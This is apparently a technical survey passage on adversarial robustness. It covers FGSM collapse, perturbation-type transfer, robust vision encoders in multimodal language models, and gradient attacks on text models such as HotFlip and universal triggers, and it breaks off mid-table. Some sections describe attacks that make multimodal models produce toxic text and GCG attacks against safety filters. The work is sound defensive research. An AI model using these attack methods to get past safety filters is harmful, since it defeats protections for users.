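Pan saved a network's weights every 100 batches during plain FGSM training, along with a running average of recent weights. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered pictures rose from 73% to 80%. Pan then moved gradually from the averaged weights to the current ones. This changed the training loss by at most 7.5%, but after the collapse it removed about 70% of the robustness. On this account, the weights drift in a direction that barely affects the training loss, and nothing corrects the drift.

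The averaged weights stayed robust throughout the collapse, so Pan's remedy resets the network to them whenever robustness on held-out images drops. This prevented the collapse in every run and reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, the best result for a fast method. But the remedy needs extra loss terms to keep the averaged weights robust, and it fails with plain FGSM training. The claim of indifference is also hard to reconcile with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run, in which accuracy on FGSM images doubled, because the loss on those images should then have fallen a great deal.

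Zhao and colleagues tested their comparison with backdoor triggers, in which a pattern shared by a whole class gives away the label. They added a term that pushes each perturbation away from the average for its class. One-step training with a random start ended at 0% accuracy under ten-step PGD without the term, but kept 34% and did not collapse when the term was added. AutoAttack, a stronger test, reduced that 34% to 14.8%. Fine-tuning a collapsed network on unaltered pictures also restored some robustness, but the collapse soon returned.

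*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) examined the loss along the FGSM direction. A collapsed network trained at 8/255 still resisted FGSM perturbations of 6/255 but failed at 2/255. It had learned to classify images correctly at the perturbation size used in training but not reliably at smaller ones, which the paper calls epsilon overfitting. Its method randomly varies the step size for each pixel and adjusts the upper limit to the curvature of the loss. The more the gradient changes between the start and end of a step, the lower the limit for the next steps.

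The comparison needs no extra gradient computation because training already calculates the gradient at both points. In one run, it also gave early warning, as the similarity between the two gradients began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged.

These accounts are largely compatible. A model can use a class pattern to classify FGSM images correctly without being robust. Along the attack direction, this would appear as a dip in the loss at the training distance, and drift describes how the weights reach that state. The accounts differ more on the role of variety. Teymourian and colleagues consider varied step sizes essential, whereas Andriushchenko and Flammarion found variety unnecessary. However, Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested an iterative attack, which can search past a dip that a fixed single step would jump over.

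### How far does scale go?

Fast methods still trail the best results. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They fitted curves that predict robust accuracy from model size and the amount and quality of training data, including synthetic images. The curves level off near 90%. People also score about 90% on the perturbed images, because some perturbations within the budget make the object unrecognisable, so the benchmark itself accounts for part of the remaining gap.

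Achieving robustness through scale alone looks impractical. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) found that more computation improves adversarial training less than it improves ordinary training.

On ImageNet, AdvXL (2024) changed the training data as well as the model size. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) describes the method as having two stages. The model first trains on altered pictures in the same way as CLIP, which learns to match pictures from the web with their captions, and then undergoes adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet. The largest AdvXL model reached about 71% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, about 11 points above the previous record.

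### Robust encoders in multimodal models

A multimodal language model answers questions about pictures. A vision encoder, usually CLIP's, turns the picture into lists of numbers, and a small connecting network converts these into embeddings that the language model can process. An attacker can therefore control the model's text by changing pixels. Malik and colleagues put different encoders into one such model, LLaVA, and trained the connecting network and language model as usual. They attacked with perturbations of up to 8/255, twice the limit used to train the robust encoders. They scored captions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions written by people, and answers to questions by accuracy.

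| Vision encoder | Captions, unaltered | Captions, attacked | Answers, unaltered | Answers, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0% |
| FARE (robust CLIP) | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| ViT-B/16, adversarially trained on ImageNet | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 10.1% |
| AdvXL-G, both stages | 85.7 | 34.4 | 45.8% | 22.4% |
| AdvXL-CLIP-L, first stage only | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |

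FARE fine-tunes CLIP on adversarial examples but keeps its outputs close to the originals, so a developer can swap it into an existing model without retraining the rest. Malik and colleagues argue that this restriction limits its robustness. The best encoder was trained without the ImageNet stage and performed best despite being smaller than AdvXL-G, so specialising in ImageNet's 1,000 labels seems to discard information needed for captioning.

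They conclude that training on captioned images is the critical factor and that scale alone is not enough. Their comparison can't fully separate the effect of captions from that of scale, because the encoder trained only on ImageNet was also smaller and had seen far less data.

They also applied the min-max formula to the multimodal model itself, using three PGD steps on the picture to raise the loss on the correct text. With the standard CLIP encoder, this lowered the caption score on unaltered pictures from 100.3 to 54.8, and the caption and answer scores were both zero under the strongest attack. Starting from AdvXL-CLIP-L, the same training raised the attacked scores to 43.5 for captions and 30.2% for answers, but lowered the scores on unaltered pictures by 4 and 2.5 points, respectively. The training worked best with the encoder fixed, as updating it too reduced the attacked caption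 score from 43.5 to 35.1.

With random noise added to its input images, the standard CLIP version scored about as well under attack as the robust models, even when the attacker averaged over the noise. Malik and colleagues caution that this protection does not extend to fully adaptive white-box attackers. The robust encoders also helped against a threat they had not been trained for. When an attacker optimised an image to accompany a harmful request, models with these encoders produced much less toxic text.

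## Does a model trained against one kind of image change resist other kinds?

A network trained on PGD examples usually withstands other gradient attacks that stay within the same limit on pixel changes. An attacker may instead change a few pixels by a large amount, warp the picture or rotate it.

### How much two limits differ

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If each is scaled from 0 to 1, an L-infinity budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every number by up to about 0.031, for a total L2 length of up to 0.031 × √150,528, or about 12.2. An L2 budget of 3 allows about a quarter of that length. Spread evenly, it changes each number by about 2/255. But the attacker can also use the whole L2 budget to change nine numbers from 0 to 1, which the L-infinity budget doesn't allow.

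Both limits therefore allow many of the same faint changes, but each also allows changes that the other rules out. A third common limit, the L1 norm, caps the sum of the absolute changes, so attacks under it tend to make large changes to very few pixels.

### Training on one type, testing on others

In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes, each against one type of image change at one size. They used five types: changes limited by L-infinity, L2 or L1 distance, an elastic attack that warps the picture smoothly, and a JPEG attack that alters the frequency components JPEG files use to store a picture. They then tested each network against 32 attacks, which covered all five types at several sizes.

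Training against L2 attacks transferred well to other attacks. Compared with L-infinity training, it gave slightly lower accuracy against L-infinity attacks but higher accuracy against all others. Training against elastic attacks, which warp the image, transferred poorly. Training on strong warps generally helped against strong warps, but lowered accuracy against all other attacks.

The team then added attacks that optimise artificial fog, snow and Gabor noise (a striped texture). In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) score a network on each attack by its accuracy over six attack sizes, as a percentage of the best accuracy achieved by training on that attack. The last column averages the scores for six attacks that none of these networks had trained on: L1, elastic, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor.

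| Training (ε on the scale from 0 to 255) | Accuracy, unaltered | L-infinity score | L2 score | Six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, ε = 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, ε = 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, ε = 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| L-infinity 8 and L2 2,400 together | 76.5% | 80.0 | 87.3 | 50.8 |

Raising the L-infinity training budget from 4 to 32 improved the L-infinity score but lowered the score on the unseen attacks by 10 points. A developer who tested only with L-infinity attacks would have picked the network that was less robust to the unseen ones.

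Geometry probably explains part of the advantage of L2 training. An L2 budget of 2,400, spread evenly, moves every number by about 6, so the changes allowed in L2 training include every L-infinity change up to ε = 6. L-infinity training at ε = 32 never moves a number by more than 32, whereas an L2 attacker with a budget of 2,400 can move 88 numbers across the full range. But this overlap can't explain all of the advantage, since L2 training also helped against elastic warps, snow and Gabor noise. Fog was the only attack tested against which it didn't help substantially.

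### Unforeseen attacks on full ImageNet

A 2023 revision of the benchmark uses all 1,000 ImageNet classes and eight main attacks. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) defines each attack as a function that takes a picture and a set of adjustable numbers and returns an altered picture. The kaleidoscope attack, for example, overlays coloured polygons. PGD searches over the adjustable numbers instead of the pixels. The benchmark score is the unweighted average of accuracy under the eight attacks.

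| Model and training | Unaltered | L-infinity, 4/255 | JPEG | Elastic | Kaleidoscope | Snow | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, L-infinity 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 6.9% | 11.8% | 0.7% | 15.6% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, L2 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 39.7% | 11.9% | 0.3% | 15.4% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-base, L-infinity 4/255 | 76.1% | 58.0% | 39.0% | 23.8% | 2.5% | 30.2% | 22.3% |
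| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 87.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 39.1% | 16.1% | 4.0% | 19.2% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, no adversarial training | 86.1% | 15.3% | 14.3% | 42.6% | 46.2% | 14.2% | 27.7% |

Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 training as the stronger baseline, but on ResNet-50 its lead over L-infinity training comes entirely from the JPEG attack. Over the other seven attacks, the L2-trained network averages 10.2% accuracy and the L-infinity-trained network 10.4%. The JPEG advantage may not hold for other architectures, since a ConvNeXt trained on L-infinity changes reached 39.0% accuracy under that attack.

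The bottom two rows are more surprising. ConvNeXt-V2 has no resistance to small L-infinity changes, yet it withstands warps and polygons better than any adversarially trained network in the table. DINOv2, which was trained on a very large collection of unlabeled pictures, has the best average. These models differ from the ResNet-50 in size, architecture and data, so the comparison doesn't isolate a cause, but it does show that a model can have some resistance to unforeseen attacks without L-infinity robustness. Even the best model still fails on more than 70% of attacked pictures.

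Adversarial training also combines well with other methods. On CIFAR-10, L-infinity training at 4/255 scored 37.3% on a similar set of unforeseen attacks, and PixMix, which blends other images into the training pictures, scored 15.0%. Using both raised the score to 45.1%.

### Rotations and translations

Rotating a picture by a few degrees changes many pixels a lot, although a person hardly notices. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) allowed rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to about 10% of the image's width and height. They only had to choose the angle, the horizontal shift and the vertical shift, so they could try 775 combinations per picture and keep the one on which the model did worst.

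| Network | Unaltered | Worst rotation and shift | Worst shift only | Worst rotation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.3% | 26.0% | 89.8% | 71.0% |
| MNIST, L-infinity training | 98.7% | 1.2% | 34.1% | 72.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6% | 2.8% | 66.2% | 24.7% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity training | 80.2% | 6.0% | 59.0% | 21.0% |

L-infinity training made the MNIST network far more vulnerable to shifts, but not to rotations. It made little difference on CIFAR-10.

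Gradient attacks were poor at finding harmful rotations and shifts because the loss has many low peaks as the angle and position vary. An ordinary ImageNet network kept 63.1% accuracy under a 200-step gradient attack, 47.8% under the worst of 10 random transformations, and 31.4% under the full search. The researchers therefore trained on the worst of 10 random transformations, which raised accuracy under the full search to 52.8% on ImageNet and up to 71.2% on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training therefore also works against spatial changes, provided the inner maximisation uses a search suited to them.

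### A problem where two kinds of robustness conflict

Perhaps a better training method would give resistance to everything at once. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that for some data no method can. In their model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has one strong feature and d weak ones:

$$x_0=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p_0\\ -y & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad x_1,\dots,x_d\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,\,1),\qquad \eta=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt d}.$$

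If d = 10,000 and α = 3, then η = 0.03. A single weak feature is nearly useless, because its average is ±0.03 and its noise has a standard deviation of 1. But the sum of all 10,000 features has an average of ±300 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time.

An L-infinity attacker with a budget of 2η = 0.06 can shift every weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong label. This moves the sum's average from +300 to −300, or the reverse, but cannot change the sign of x₀. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip x₀ from +1 to −1, but can shift the sum by at most 2. A classifier that uses only x₀ therefore resists the L-infinity attack and fails against the L1 attack, and one that uses only the sum does the opposite.

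Combining the features doesn't help, because the two attacks give inputs with opposite labels exactly the same distribution. After the L-infinity attack, an input with label +1 has an x₀ that looks like class +1 and weak features that look like class −1. So does an input with label −1 after the L1 attack flips x₀.

Let a be the probability that a classifier answers +1 on inputs like these, and b the probability that it answers +1 when x₀ looks like −1 and the weak features look like +1. Its accuracies are

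$$\text{L-infinity: }\tfrac12(1+a-b),\qquad \text{L1: }\tfrac12(1+b-a).$$

Every classifier's accuracies under the two attacks add up to 100%. If accuracy is 90% under one attack, it is 10% under the other, so the average is 50%, no better than guessing.

A similar theorem covers L-infinity changes and spatial changes (rotations or shifts). In its setting, the spatial attacker moves the strong feature to one of N positions among the weak features, where it is hard to find. A classifier that ignores those positions must rely on weak features, which the L-infinity attacker can reverse.

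The conflict depends on the attackers' budgets. If the L-infinity attacker in the example can change each feature by only 0.015, the sum still averages 150 in the right direction and gives the correct label about 93% of the time. The L1 attacker can barely change the sum, so a classifier that uses it resists both attackers. Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that real data are far more complicated than their model, so experiments are needed to show whether photographs produce a conflict.

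### Training on several types at once

They tried two ways to train on several types. The "avg" strategy trains on an adversarial example of every type for each picture, and the "max" strategy trains only on the one with the highest loss. On CIFAR-10, with budgets of 4/255 for L-infinity and 7.84 for L1, they measured:

| Training | Unaltered | L-infinity | L1 | Worse of the two for each picture |
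|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| L1 only | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Both, "avg" | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Both, "max" | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

Training on both attack types was clearly worthwhile. If training on one type had not interfered with the other, the last column could have reached 66.2%, the lower of the accuracies of the two models trained on a single type, so covering both lowered accuracy by about 5 points. L1 training also helped much more against L-infinity attacks than L-infinity training helped against L1 attacks.

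Results were worse on MNIST. Networks trained on one attack type each reached 91.1% accuracy against L-infinity, 78.5% against L1 and 71.8% against L2 attacks, but the best network trained on all three resisted every attack on only 52.4% of digits. This was partly because L-infinity training on MNIST produces thresholding filters that mask gradients. An L2 attacker can push a few black pixels past the threshold of about 0.3, but the gradient at a black pixel is nearly flat, so it doesn't help the attacker choose which pixels to push. The L-infinity-trained network kept 78.1% accuracy under L2 PGD but only 14.0% under an attack that uses no gradients. Networks trained on all three types learned the same thresholds, so PGD training can also cause gradient masking.

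Training a model against two kinds of image change doesn't guarantee the same robustness to mixtures of them. Tramèr and Boneh split the allowed change between a small rotation or shift and a small L-infinity change. The accuracy of networks trained against both kinds fell from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Mixing L-infinity and L1 changes lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 3 points, as their theory predicts for networks that are nearly linear around each image.

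Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, argued that part of the shortfall came from the search. The "max" strategy runs a complete attack for each type and compares only the end results. Their method, multi steepest descent (MSD), compares the types at every step:

$$\delta_p=\Pi_p\big(\delta_t+v_p(\delta_t)\big)\ \text{for each limit } p,\qquad \delta_{t+1}=\arg\max_{\delta_p}L(\theta,x+\delta_p,y).$$

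Here v_p is the best small step under limit p, and Π_p is the projection for that limit. The attack might take an L-infinity step first and then an L1 step, whichever raises the loss more. On CIFAR-10, with budgets of 0.03 for L-infinity, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1, the results were:

| Training | Unaltered | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
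| L2 only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| "max" | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| "avg" | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

MSD was 2.7 points less accurate than the specialist against L-infinity attacks, and 9 points less accurate than L2 training on unaltered pictures. On MNIST, it raised accuracy against all attacks from 42.1% with "max" to 58.4%, but its accuracy against L-infinity attacks alone was 62.7%, compared with the specialist's 90.3%.

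The size of the gain depends on which networks MSD is compared with. Maini and colleagues trained the "max" and "avg" networks in the table themselves, and they report that both methods are hard to tune. MSD reached 63.2% on CIFAR-10, compared with the 61.1% that Tramèr and Boneh had published for the same two budgets and a similar network. That closes about two-fifths of the gap between 61.1% and 66.2%.

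Training a model on attacks from several norms may do little to protect it from other kinds of attack. In the 100-class ImageNet experiments, joint L-infinity and L2 training took twice the computation of L2 training and raised the best average on unseen attacks from 50.7 to 50.9. On CIFAR-10, a method from Kaufmann and colleagues that learns which noise to train on probably has an advantage of about 5 points over single-norm training. They report an improvement from 21.4% to 51.1%, but their other CIFAR-10 results include networks trained on a single norm that score 41.5% and 45.8%.

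### Work from 2026

Making models robust to mixed types of image change remains an active research problem, which new methods such as *TaFD* (2026) address. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that six large vision models from OpenAI and Meta were generally not robust to nine kinds of ordinary edit, including JPEG compression and brightness changes, even though nobody had optimised the edits to fool them.

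*Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) instead adds random noise inside the network. Noise correlated across units raised accuracy from 0% to 33% under AutoPGD (a version of PGD that sets its own step size), from 28% to 63% on rotated pictures, and from 46% to 78% on partly covered ones. Accuracy on elastically warped pictures fell slightly, from 79% to 77%. Noise that was independent across units helped much less, raising accuracy to only 8% under AutoPGD and 31% on rotated pictures.

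Noise can mask gradients, but two of the usual signs of masking are absent here. Iterative attacks beat the one-step attack, and the gradient-free attack was the weakest of the four. Popovic and colleagues warn about relying on such checks for noisy networks, and that warning still applies to the AutoPGD figure.

In the image experiments, resistance to one kind of change carried over to some other kinds but not all. Adversarial training protects against the changes it covers and usually against sets that overlap with them, such as L-infinity changes after L2 training. Resistance to less similar changes is harder to predict. L2 training helped against snow, while L-infinity training on MNIST made small shifts far more damaging. Developers therefore have to test each kind of change an attacker might plausibly use, at several sizes and in combination.

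## What happens to gradient attacks and adversarial training when the input is text?

FGSM has no direct counterpart in text because a token can't be changed by a small amount. A language model receives each token as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, where the current token's entry is 1 and all the others are 0. An FGSM step of 0.01 would turn the 1 into 0.99 or 1.01 and the zeros into 0.01 or −0.01, and no text produces such a vector. A slightly shifted embedding rarely matches the embedding of any token either.

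An attacker could replace the shifted embedding with the nearest real one, but that may change the meaning of the text. A person will see the same object in two pictures that differ by at most 2 per pixel, but two words with nearby embeddings can have opposite meanings. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016) examined a film-review classifier in which the three embeddings nearest to "good" were those of "great", "decent" and "bad". Models learn embeddings from the contexts in which words appear, and "good" and "bad" appear in much the same ones. A classifier should change its answer when "good" is replaced with "bad", so the change doesn't show that the classifier made a mistake.

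Researchers have adapted gradient attacks to text in two ways. Some let the attack change embeddings freely, which keeps the gradient methods but produces inputs that nobody can type. Others restrict the attack to real tokens and use the gradient only to guide a search.

### Shifting the embeddings

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow shifted the embeddings. Write s for the embeddings of all the words in a text, joined into one long vector. Their perturbation is

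$$r=-\epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2},\qquad g=\nabla_s\log p(y\mid s;\theta).$$

The log-probability of the correct label is the negative of the loss, so the minus sign makes the step raise the loss. This step is the L2 version of FGSM. Training adds the loss on s + r to the ordinary loss.

Pixels have a fixed scale, but a model learns its own embeddings, and this gives it an easy way out. If it multiplies every embedding by 100 and divides the next layer's weights by 100, its outputs on ordinary text stay the same, but a step of length ε has only a hundredth of the effect. To prevent this, Miyato and colleagues normalise each embedding v:

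$$\bar v_k=\frac{v_k-\mathrm{E}(v)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(v)}}.$$

The mean and variance run over the whole vocabulary and weight each word by how often it occurs.

The steps were small, by a rough calculation. After normalisation, each number in an embedding has a variance of about 1, so a typical embedding of 256 numbers has a length of about 16. The film reviews averaged 239 words, so s has a length of about 16 × √239, or 247. The researchers found that ε = 5, about 2% of that length, worked very well. Two unrelated words lie about 16 × √2, or 23, apart, so the attack could not turn one into the other even if it put the whole perturbation into a single word. The inner maximisation therefore searched a region containing hardly any real text besides the original.

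Miyato and colleagues did not intend the method as a defence, since an attacker presumably has no access to the embedding layer. They wanted a regulariser, and they also tried a variant called virtual adversarial training. It looks for the shift that most changes the model's predicted probabilities, then penalises that change. Because this needs no correct label, the model can also train on unlabelled text. Error rates on unaltered test texts were:

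| Test set | Ordinary training | Adversarial | Virtual adversarial | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 7.39% | 6.21% | 5.91% | 6.09% |
| Elec (product reviews) | 6.24% | 5.61% | 5.54% | 5.40% |
| RCV1 (news topics) | 7.40% | 7.12% | 7.05% | 6.97% |
| Rotten Tomatoes (short film reviews) | 17.9% | 16.8% | 19.1% | 16.6% |
| DBpedia (Wikipedia categories) | 0.90% | 0.79% | 0.76% | not reported |

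Adversarial training lowered the error on all five datasets. Random noise in place of the gradient step reduced it much less, to 7.20% on IMDB. Virtual adversarial training did worse than ordinary training on Rotten Tomatoes, probably because the loss on nearly eight million unlabelled texts outweighed the loss on fewer than ten thousand labelled ones. The embeddings also improved, with "bad" falling from third to 19th among the nearest neighbours of "good".

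### FreeLB, SMART and ALUM

Three later methods applied the idea to BERT and RoBERTa, which are encoder models that take a whole text as input and return a label or score instead of generating a reply.

*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) perturbs the embeddings with several PGD steps. Each step needs a backward pass through the network, which also yields the gradient for the parameters with almost no extra computation. FreeLB averages these parameter gradients across the steps and updates the parameters once, so the model trains on perturbations of several sizes. Ordinary PGD training uses only the parameter gradient from the final perturbation.

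Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, add a penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$R(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\|\tilde x_i-x_i\|\le\epsilon}\ell\big(f(\tilde x_i;\theta),\,f(x_i;\theta)\big).$$

Here xᵢ stands for the embeddings of a text, f gives the model's predicted probabilities, and ℓ measures how far two sets of probabilities differ. The penalty is small when no allowed shift changes the prediction much. A second term penalizes updates that change the model's predictions too much. *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) applied a similar penalty, in a method called ALUM, during both pre-training and fine-tuning.

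All three improved results on ordinary test data. FreeLB raised BERT's overall score on GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4. SMART raised BERT's accuracy from 84.5% to 85.6% on MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, and from 63.5% to 71.2% on RTE, a much smaller set of the same kind. ALUM makes each training step about 1.5 times slower, so Liu and colleagues compared it with a BERT that had trained for the same time on ordinary text. ALUM still scored higher on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, with 90.8 against 89.6. (The score, F1, measures the overlap in words between the model's answer and the correct one.)

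The evidence on robustness was much weaker. Zhu and colleagues measured how far 2,000 steps of PGD on the embeddings could raise the loss. On CoLA, which tests whether sentences are grammatical, the median rise was 0.00061 after ordinary fine-tuning, 0.00014 after FreeLB, and 0.0128 after ordinary PGD training, which made the model less robust. Even the rise of 0.00061 is negligible, so the attack did almost no harm to the undefended model.

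Zhu and colleagues call their attack on embeddings strictly stronger than an attack on text, because it can produce embeddings that match no word. This is true only if the attack can also change an embedding enough to reach another word's. SMART and ALUM let each number in an embedding change by only 0.00001, which is too little to reach another word's embedding.

SMART tested robustness on ANLI, a set of sentence pairs that people wrote to fool earlier models. RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 49.7% to 57.1% with SMART training. This is a real improvement on hard questions, but nobody had searched for inputs that fool the SMART model in particular, so the result is little evidence of its worst-case accuracy.

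### Why did accuracy on ordinary text go up?

Adversarial training had cut the accuracy of Xie and colleagues' ResNet-152 on unaltered ImageNet pictures from 78.9% to 62.3%. *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for the difference between images and text. It starts from the manifold conjecture, which holds that real data lie on a surface with few dimensions inside a space with many more, and that models behave unpredictably away from that surface. Earlier work had linked training on adversarial examples off the surface to better robustness, and training on adversarial examples on the surface to better accuracy on ordinary data.

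An attack produces one kind or the other depending on the intrinsic dimension of the layer it perturbs, which is the number of variables needed to describe the data there. Suppose a layer represents each text by 768 numbers. If the data vary in only 20 directions, nearly every perturbation leaves the surface, but a perturbation is much more likely to stay close to it if they vary in 400.

Altinisik and colleagues estimated each layer's intrinsic dimension relative to its width. In BERT and RoBERTa, it is high in the first layers and falls towards the last. The image models they tested show the opposite pattern, as do three text-generating decoder models (Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral). On this account, shifting BERT's word embeddings mostly produces examples on the surface, which improve accuracy but add little robustness, while shifting pixels does the reverse.

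Their method, SMAAT, therefore perturbs whichever layer l has the lowest relative intrinsic dimension:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f_{l\to n}(f_{1\to l}(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The first part of the network processes the text as usual, the attack shifts the result by δ, and the remaining layers produce the answer. For BERT the best layer is the last, so the attack's gradient has only a short way to travel. Altinisik and colleagues tested BERT against three attacks that replace words with similar ones. They compared SMAAT with FreeLB++, a later version of FreeLB that also perturbs the first layer:

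| Training | AG News, unaltered | AG News, attacked | IMDB, unaltered | IMDB, attacked | Yelp, unaltered | Yelp, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5% | 34.2% | 92.2% | 8.7% | 97.0% | 8.0% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 47.1% | 93.2% | 32.6% | 95.6% | 10.6% |
| SMAAT | 94.6% | 73.5% | 92.2% | 67.4% | 97.0% | 75.9% |

The attacked columns show accuracy averaged over the three attacks. FreeLB++ mostly fits the account: it was modestly robust, and its accuracy on unaltered text rose except on Yelp, where it fell. In a separate test on Yelp, robustness rose steadily as the team perturbed higher layers of BERT.

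SMAAT's gains are surprisingly large for a method that freezes the layers below the perturbed one and trains only the layers after it. Word-replacement attacks usually choose their swaps based on the model's confidence. If the new final layer hides changes in confidence, the attacks would fail even though harmful swaps still exist, which would be a text version of gradient masking. Testing SMAAT on swaps that fooled the original BERT would help check for this.

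SMAAT also helped safety filters, which are small classifiers that screen requests to a chat model. Under the GCG attack described below, filters trained ordinarily or with FreeLB++ caught none of the harmful requests from one benchmark, while SMAAT filters caught between 97.5% and 100%. On a second benchmark, SMAAT filters caught 96.8% with RoBERTa but only 51.6% with BERT, slightly more than the 48.5% that FreeLB++ caught.

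The size of the speed-up is unclear. The 2024 version says that SMAAT needs only 25–33% of the GPU time of standard adversarial training, but the abstract of the final version, *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training* (2025), says that SMAAT cuts GPU time by 25–33%.

Regularisation is a simpler explanation for much of the gain on ordinary text. Kurakin and colleagues had suggested that adversarial training acts as a regulariser and helps when labelled data are scarce, and SMART's results fit this. With SMART, BERT gained 7.7 points on RTE, which has 2,500 training examples, and 0.6 points on a dataset with 364,000. When Jiang and colleagues removed the adversarial penalty and kept SMART's other term, RTE accuracy was still 70.8%, so most of that gain did not require adversarial examples. The perturbations were also tiny compared with those on ImageNet. Intrinsic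 dimension may still matter, but the image and text experiments also differ in the amount of data and the size of the perturbation.

### Searching over real tokens

HotFlip, the method that Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, introduced, keeps to real text. It starts from the same linear approximation as FGSM, but considers only moves that end at another token. If a text contains token a, with embedding e_a, the estimated change in the loss from replacing it with token b is

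$$\Delta L\;\approx\;(e_b-e_a)\cdot\nabla_{e_a}L .$$

Suppose embeddings have two dimensions, the current token is at (1, 0), and the gradient of the loss there is (2, −1). A token at (1.2, −0.5) differs from the current one by (0.2, −0.5), so the estimated increase in loss is 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9. A token at (3, 1) differs by (2, 1), which gives 4 − 1 = 3. HotFlip would choose the second token because its estimate is higher. But that token is about four times as far away, and a linear approximation gets less reliable with distance. A text attacker can't take a smaller step when the loss is curved, as an image attacker can, because it has to move all the way to another token.

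In a text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70, there are 13,800 ways to change one character. Measuring the effect of each change exactly would take 13,800 runs of the model, but HotFlip estimates them all with one forward and one backward pass. To change several characters, it uses beam search, keeping the ten most promising altered texts at each stage and computing new gradients for them.

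Ebrahimi and colleagues used HotFlip to attack a character-level classifier that sorts news articles into four topics. By changing up to 10% of the characters, HotFlip caused the classifier to choose a wrong topic with at least 90% confidence for more than nine in ten articles. The changes had little effect on human readers, whose median accuracy fell from 87.5% to 85.7%.

Swapping whole words was harder. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a swap only if the two words had similar embeddings and the same part of speech, among other rules. Under these rules, one or two swaps fooled a film-review classifier on only 41 sentences, 2% of those it had classified correctly. This shows that strict rules for preserving meaning leave an attacker few options, not that word-level models are robust.

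Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, dropped the requirement that the altered text read naturally and looked for one short sequence of tokens that causes errors when added to any input. The search reuses HotFlip's gradient shortcut, as the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes. On SNLI, another set of sentence pairs, such triggers cut a model's accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55% on pairs where the second sentence follows from the first. Wallace and colleagues found that the triggers exploited biases in the training data and also worked on other models.

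### Training on real text changes

Because HotFlip is fast, Ebrahimi and colleagues could also use it for adversarial training. They compared it with Miyato and colleagues' embedding perturbations, adapted to characters, and with character changes found without gradients. They then attacked each classifier with HotFlip:

| Images or texts used in training | Error on unaltered text | Attack success rate |
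|---|---|---|
| Unaltered texts only | 8.27% | 98.2% |
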